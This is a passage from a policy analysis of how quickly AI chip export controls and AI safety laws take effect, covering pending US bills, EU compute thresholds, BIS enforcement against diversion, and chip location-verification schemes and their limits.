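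A ban on training would also fail if someone had already trained a dangerous model and others had obtained copies. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments would then have to find groups of chips far too small for satellites to identify, and the hundreds of small orders that hardly affect the training figures would become the main difficulty.

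## What would shorten the delay, and at what cost?

BIS could shorten the delay most, without any new law, by sending letters that restrict sales to suspected companies. It can do this within days, yet it waited 17 months after inspecting Megaspeed before blacklisting it. Most other remedies would save weeks or months. Some would mainly widen what the controls cover, and governments often argue more about coverage than about speed.

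Congress is close to passing three bills that bear on the delay.

| Bill | Main effect | Progress before December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act | Gives allies a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking equipment | House committee approved it in April |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location or inventory checks on exported AI chips | House committee approved it in March |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of the best AI chips to China for at least 18 months | Offered as an amendment to the defence bill in June |

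None of them was law on 5 December 2026. Two days earlier, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. McGuire expects all three to pass by the end of the year. But Congress has dropped a similar measure at a late stage before. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, passed the Senate in 2025, but Lawfare reports that negotiators removed it from the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia.

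### Thresholds that change without a new law

The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers the Act gives it. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. The procedure is therefore fairly quick once the Commission has decided on a change, and most of the delay comes before then. The Commission has been considering an update since at least July 2025.

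A threshold tied to the largest training run would update automatically, but developers would not know in advance whether the law covered them. One compromise would be to recalculate the threshold once a year and apply it only to training runs that start afterwards. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, the threshold would be out of date by up to a factor of five before each revision, compared with a factor of 73 for the EU's threshold by August 2026. California's arrangement is weaker because a state department only recommends updates each year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

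The AI Overwatch Act would make chip thresholds harder to change. The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would bar BIS from revising the technical limits until two years after the government had sent Congress a national AI strategy. Any revision would then need a majority vote of an interagency committee and 30 days' consultation with Congress.

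A frozen chip threshold does not let more powerful chips through, but a new design could avoid every limit, as the A800 did in 2022. The draft reduces that risk by covering data-centre chips with high memory bandwidth as well as those with a high TPP. The H20, which stayed below the 2023 thresholds, has nearly three times the memory bandwidth at which the draft's controls would apply. BIS could presumably still restrict other chips under its ordinary powers.

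### Rules that take effect at once

American officials have already shortened the delay for chip controls by giving companies little or no notice. BIS published its December 2024 rules on 5 December and made them effective from 2 December, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. For certain items, companies had until 31 December to comply. By contrast, Japan and the Netherlands gave two months' notice of their 2023 rules.

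Saving even a month or two matters. If sales of computing power double every nine months, about 7 per cent of all the AI computing power ever sold will be sold during a one-month notice period, and 14 per cent during a two-month period. Most of it goes to buyers the rule does not affect, but restricted buyers have the strongest reason to buy before the rule takes effect.

Rules that take effect immediately can leave companies unsure how to comply. When the remote-access rule took effect in November 2026, companies had no agreed way to decide which data centres count as linked. They may also struggle to get clear answers from BIS, because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Morrison Foerster notes that the rule includes a conditional 30-day exception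 for shipments already on their way, which removes one of the worst problems with immediate effect.

A rule made without consultation can also be short-lived. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its blacklist restrictions, with immediate effect, to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China retaliated, and about six weeks later BIS suspended the rule for a year (BIS, 2025).

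Immediate effect makes less sense for AI safety laws. Developers need time to prepare documents and tests, and a model released early can still come under the duties later. The EU could instead have let the Commission demand information and access from August 2025, and impose fines for breaches of the safety duties from August 2026. Officials could then have examined at least some of the large models released between those dates.

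### A deadline for allies

The MATCH Act would set a deadline for negotiating matching export controls with allies. The version approved in committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would give American agencies 90 days to list the most important chipmaking equipment and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The agencies would start negotiating with allies immediately. If an ally had not adopted matching controls by the deadline, the United States would extend its controls to that ally's equipment, for example by restricting the American components inside it. The United States could lift those added controls once the ally adopted matching ones.

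*Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the original bill gave allies 150 days. The committee's version gives them 240 days and allows one 60-day extension. Faisal reports that the version now attached to the defence bill gives them 150 days.

| Deadline or past case | Days |
|---|---|
| Dutch rules of 2025 | 120 |
| MATCH Act, version reported in December | 150 |
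| MATCH Act, committee version | 240 |
| Japanese rules of 2023 | 289 |
| MATCH Act, committee version with extension | 300 |
| Dutch rules of 2023 | 329 |

A 150-day limit would have roughly halved the delay in the first round, while the extended committee version would barely have changed it. Neither would have sped up the Dutch update of 2025. A deadline does not necessarily make allies act faster. The Dutch took almost 11 months to follow the American restrictions of October 2023 on two older ASML machines.

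Buyers would also know the deadline and could stockpile before it. If ASML's sales continue at their third-quarter pace and Chinese customers keep buying a fifth of the total, those customers will buy about €3.8 billion of its products in 150 days, including some that the Act would restrict. The committee version addresses this by allowing an extension only if officials report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

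The bill has support in both parties. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 Republican and 9 Democratic cosponsors in the House, and the sponsors of the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* include the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon as the primary targets. The Dutch government objects on grounds of sovereignty, and it may be less willing to help with inspections and intelligence if Washington overrides it. According to Faisal, negotiators have made one concession, under which ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

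#### Smaller groups and new powers

Like-minded countries can also agree on controls among themselves, which avoids Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States can reward those that join, as it did in September 2024, when BIS created a licence exemption for countries that adopt matching controls on items such as quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. Allies give up less sovereignty this way than under the MATCH Act, but each government still has to write its own rules, and the reward may not be enough. South Korea had not adopted equivalent chip controls three months after Washington offered it an exemption.

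New legal powers would take longer to obtain. The EU's last full revision of its dual-use regulation took five years, from the Commission's proposal in 2016 to entry into force in 2021. A single country could legislate faster. But the Netherlands and Japan already had the powers they needed for their 2023 rules, so new powers would mainly let allies restrict more kinds of buyers, uses and services.

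### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to have exported AI chips fitted with a means of showing whether someone has diverted them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, explains that the committee's version lets Commerce choose among several methods, including physical audits and location checks over the internet. An internet check can work like this:

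1. The manufacturer puts a secret digital key inside each chip and keeps a matching public key.
2. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. Nobody can prepare the answer beforehand, because the number is new each time.
4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. Suppose a server in Singapore is checking a chip that should be just across the border in Malaysia. A reply within 3 milliseconds places the chip within 300 kilometres, which rules out China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not reply over fibre in less than 26 milliseconds. Its owner could slow the reply to make the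 chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a working demonstration that a small team of software engineers built on an H100 in a few weeks with readily available software. The foundation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that the method should also work on Nvidia chips already abroad.

#### What the check can miss

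Real networks add delays because cables take indirect routes and equipment needs time to process the signal. These delays enlarge the area where a chip could be, so the check needs servers close to the chips. Even a nearby server may not help near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a 3-millisecond reply to a server there would not show which country the chip was in.

Someone who extracted the secret key could answer the location check from an ordinary computer in Malaysia while the chip worked in Shenzhen. The check therefore depends on how well the manufacturer protects the key. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the network. The missing answer would alert investigators, but it would not stop the chip from working or show where it had gone. Honest owners would cause false alarms too, since chips break down or sit in warehouses. If 1 per cent of a million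 chips failed to answer, officials would have 10,000 cases to investigate.

A location check also does not show who is using the chip. A server in Malaysia that a Chinese company rented over the internet would have passed.

Whoever runs the method would gradually build a map of the world's AI data centres, which would be valuable to spies and saboteurs, even though the method does not need to read customers' data. Customers may also fear that a government could use the same connection to disable their chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and cited American proposals to track chips. If American chips report their location, Chinese companies that buy chips legally have a reason to prefer domestic ones.

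#### How much time it would save

Regular location checks could reveal a missing chip within days. In the Megaspeed case, investigators and reporters were still trying to account for tens of thousands of chips more than a year after the inquiry began. But no government has tested location checks on a large scale, so nobody has measured how much time they would save. They also would not speed up an investigation after the first alert. Their main value would be to uncover schemes that would otherwise go unnoticed.

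The committee's version gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. If the bill becomes law this month and Commerce takes the full year, chips sold during that year could make up about 60 per cent of all AI computing power sold by December 2027. Software checks on older chips would recover some of the loss. Rehman, who has no legal training, thinks the deadline is far too long and objects that audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips beforehand, so visits should be random or at very short notice.

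The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Among outside supporters, FDD Action (2026) cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that the Trump administration, in its AI plan, tells officials to explore location verification.

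Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that semiconductor companies have been less enthusiastic. According to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America, Nvidia privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the tracking requirements were feasible, so the companies' objections probably aren't mainly technical. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which Faisal says can track processors for government audits. That could start sooner than a legal requirement, but the government would be relying on Nvidia to check sales that Nvidia profits from.

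### More inspectors and stricter checks on buyers

The $450 million the administration has requested for BIS in 2027 would pay for more inspectors, but they would still need the host country's permission to work abroad. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* describes a 2022 rule that lets the United States tighten restrictions on companies when their governments prevent inspections. Under the accompanying policy, BIS can put a company on a warning list after 60 days of obstruction and start the process of blacklisting it after another 60. A similar timetable for suspected diversion would have forced a decision on Megaspeed in 2025.

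Checks by sellers can stop a diversion before it begins. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the January 2026 rule on H200s requires the exporter to confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale, and requires the Chinese importer to screen its own customers. BIS could extend these requirements to sales in Southeast Asia.

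Chip factories already work under a stricter approach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. This requires proof before production, when a refusal can still keep the chip out of China. It also makes business harder for small, honest designers without an established reputation. The November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

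McGuire sees the Megaspeed affair as a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to report possible diversion to the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. Sellers would still lose money by refusing an order, so the government would also need strong penalties.

### Acting before a criminal case is ready

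BIS can require a licence for a particular product or customer by writing to individual companies. The American government restricted Nvidia's H20 this way in April 2025. BIS could have sent such letters to Nvidia's server makers and distributors in June 2025, after inspecting Megaspeed. If those companies had complied, Megaspeed would not have received the GB300 chips delivered that November, equivalent to about 40,000 H100s at the B200's conversion rate.

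Blacklisting a buyer covers more sellers than letters do, because letters bind only the companies that receive them and a reseller unknown to BIS could keep selling. If BIS can show that a violation is imminent, it could also use a temporary denial order, which cuts a company off from American exports for up to 180 days and can be renewed. The time limit makes an early mistake less damaging, but a cloud company that cannot buy chips for six months may still lose its customers and lenders, even if it has done nothing wrong. A fair system would offer a quick appeal and require officials to present better evidence before renewing an order.

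Making intermediaries liable would also encourage them to investigate suspicious buyers. BIS can already impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew it was breaking the rules, but collecting the money from a small foreign reseller with few assets is difficult. The government could instead hold large server makers responsible for diversion further down the chain, unless they could show they had carried out specified checks. Server makers would then have a strong reason to avoid risky customers, but they might also refuse small companies in Malaysia or Thailand because checking them costs more than the sale is worth.

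### Making the rules harder to reverse

The AI Overwatch Act would stop an administration from abandoning restrictions that had taken years to put in place, but it would not shorten any stage of enforcement lag. Under the June draft, BIS would have to refuse all licences for the most powerful chips. Less powerful chips, including the H200, could go to China only after BIS had given Congress 30 days to examine each licence, or 60 in summer. Existing licences would end immediately.

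This protection has limits. Congress could block a licence only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president can veto. He would often be defending his own officials' decision, so opponents would usually need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override him. The Blackwell ban would also be guaranteed for only 18 months. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, that minimum will end in June 2028, seven months before the president's term does.

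The draft could save BIS some time by exempting trusted American companies from licences for chips they own and operate in most other countries. These companies would have to keep most of their computing power in the United States and pass annual checks. Staff could then spend more time on unfamiliar buyers.

Writing controls into law also makes them harder to loosen when there is a good reason to, such as a trade agreement or a mistake in the original text. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* warns that the equipment controls would become "almost immutable". The committee's version of the MATCH Act would expire after five years, which would reduce that risk.

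It is unclear whether Nvidia supports the Overwatch Act. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks, the Act's main Senate supporter, accused the company of spending $5 million to lobby against his earlier bill and now claiming to support him. The Act would cost Nvidia little immediate revenue, because the company has already stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

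### Is speed the main problem?

Some critics think faster enforcement would only make a bad policy take effect sooner. *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) argues that the United States became a leader by innovating rather than obstructing its rivals, and that each new control strengthens China's commitment to building its own semiconductor industry. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's, which helps fund better ones. The controls also cause disputes with allies and invite retaliation. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections to the three bills in July.

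The argument about Chinese industry is plausible, but recent events weaken it. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 and later the H200, Beijing restricted imports of both. The Chinese government evidently wants its own chip industry whether or not American chips are available. The June draft of the Overwatch Act would require officials to assess whether access to American chips would lead China to reduce its efforts to build one, so Congress does not treat the question as settled.

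Chinese production is still small. An estimate from early 2026 implies that Chinese factories would make fewer than 500,000 chips comparable to the H200 that year. If the world's stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents grew 2.5-fold in 2026, companies sold about 30 million. Chinese factories would then have supplied less than 2 per cent of the world's new AI computing power. Their share of the Chinese market is much larger, and it is probably growing because Nvidia has stopped its licensed sales. Smuggling and rentals make that share hard to measure.

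Supporters of export controls reply that even leaky controls can keep a great deal of computing power out of reach. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026), by a former American official, presents the controls as a way to preserve a technological and military advantage. The available figures give some support to the claim that leaky controls still work. Chinese customers provided about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue from AI hardware before the October 2023 restrictions. If they had obtained the same share of all computing power sold since 2022, they would have about 4 million H100-equivalents. China had about 1.9 million at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, or roughly 2.7 million by a later estimate that includes rentals.

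On those figures, the controls reduced China's computing power by between a third and a half, despite the leaks. That estimate is probably too high, because American companies' enormous spending on data centres would have reduced China's share anyway. Beijing's own import limits also account for some of the difference.

The critics have a stronger case when they say that the controls cannot last. Chinese companies are working on their own memory and chipmaking machines, and the MATCH Act's definition of key equipment depends on whether China can already make something comparable in large numbers. But the shorter a control's useful life, the larger the share of it that a delay uses up. If a control on chipmaking machines will work for only five years before China can replace them, spending the first year negotiating it wastes a fifth of that time.
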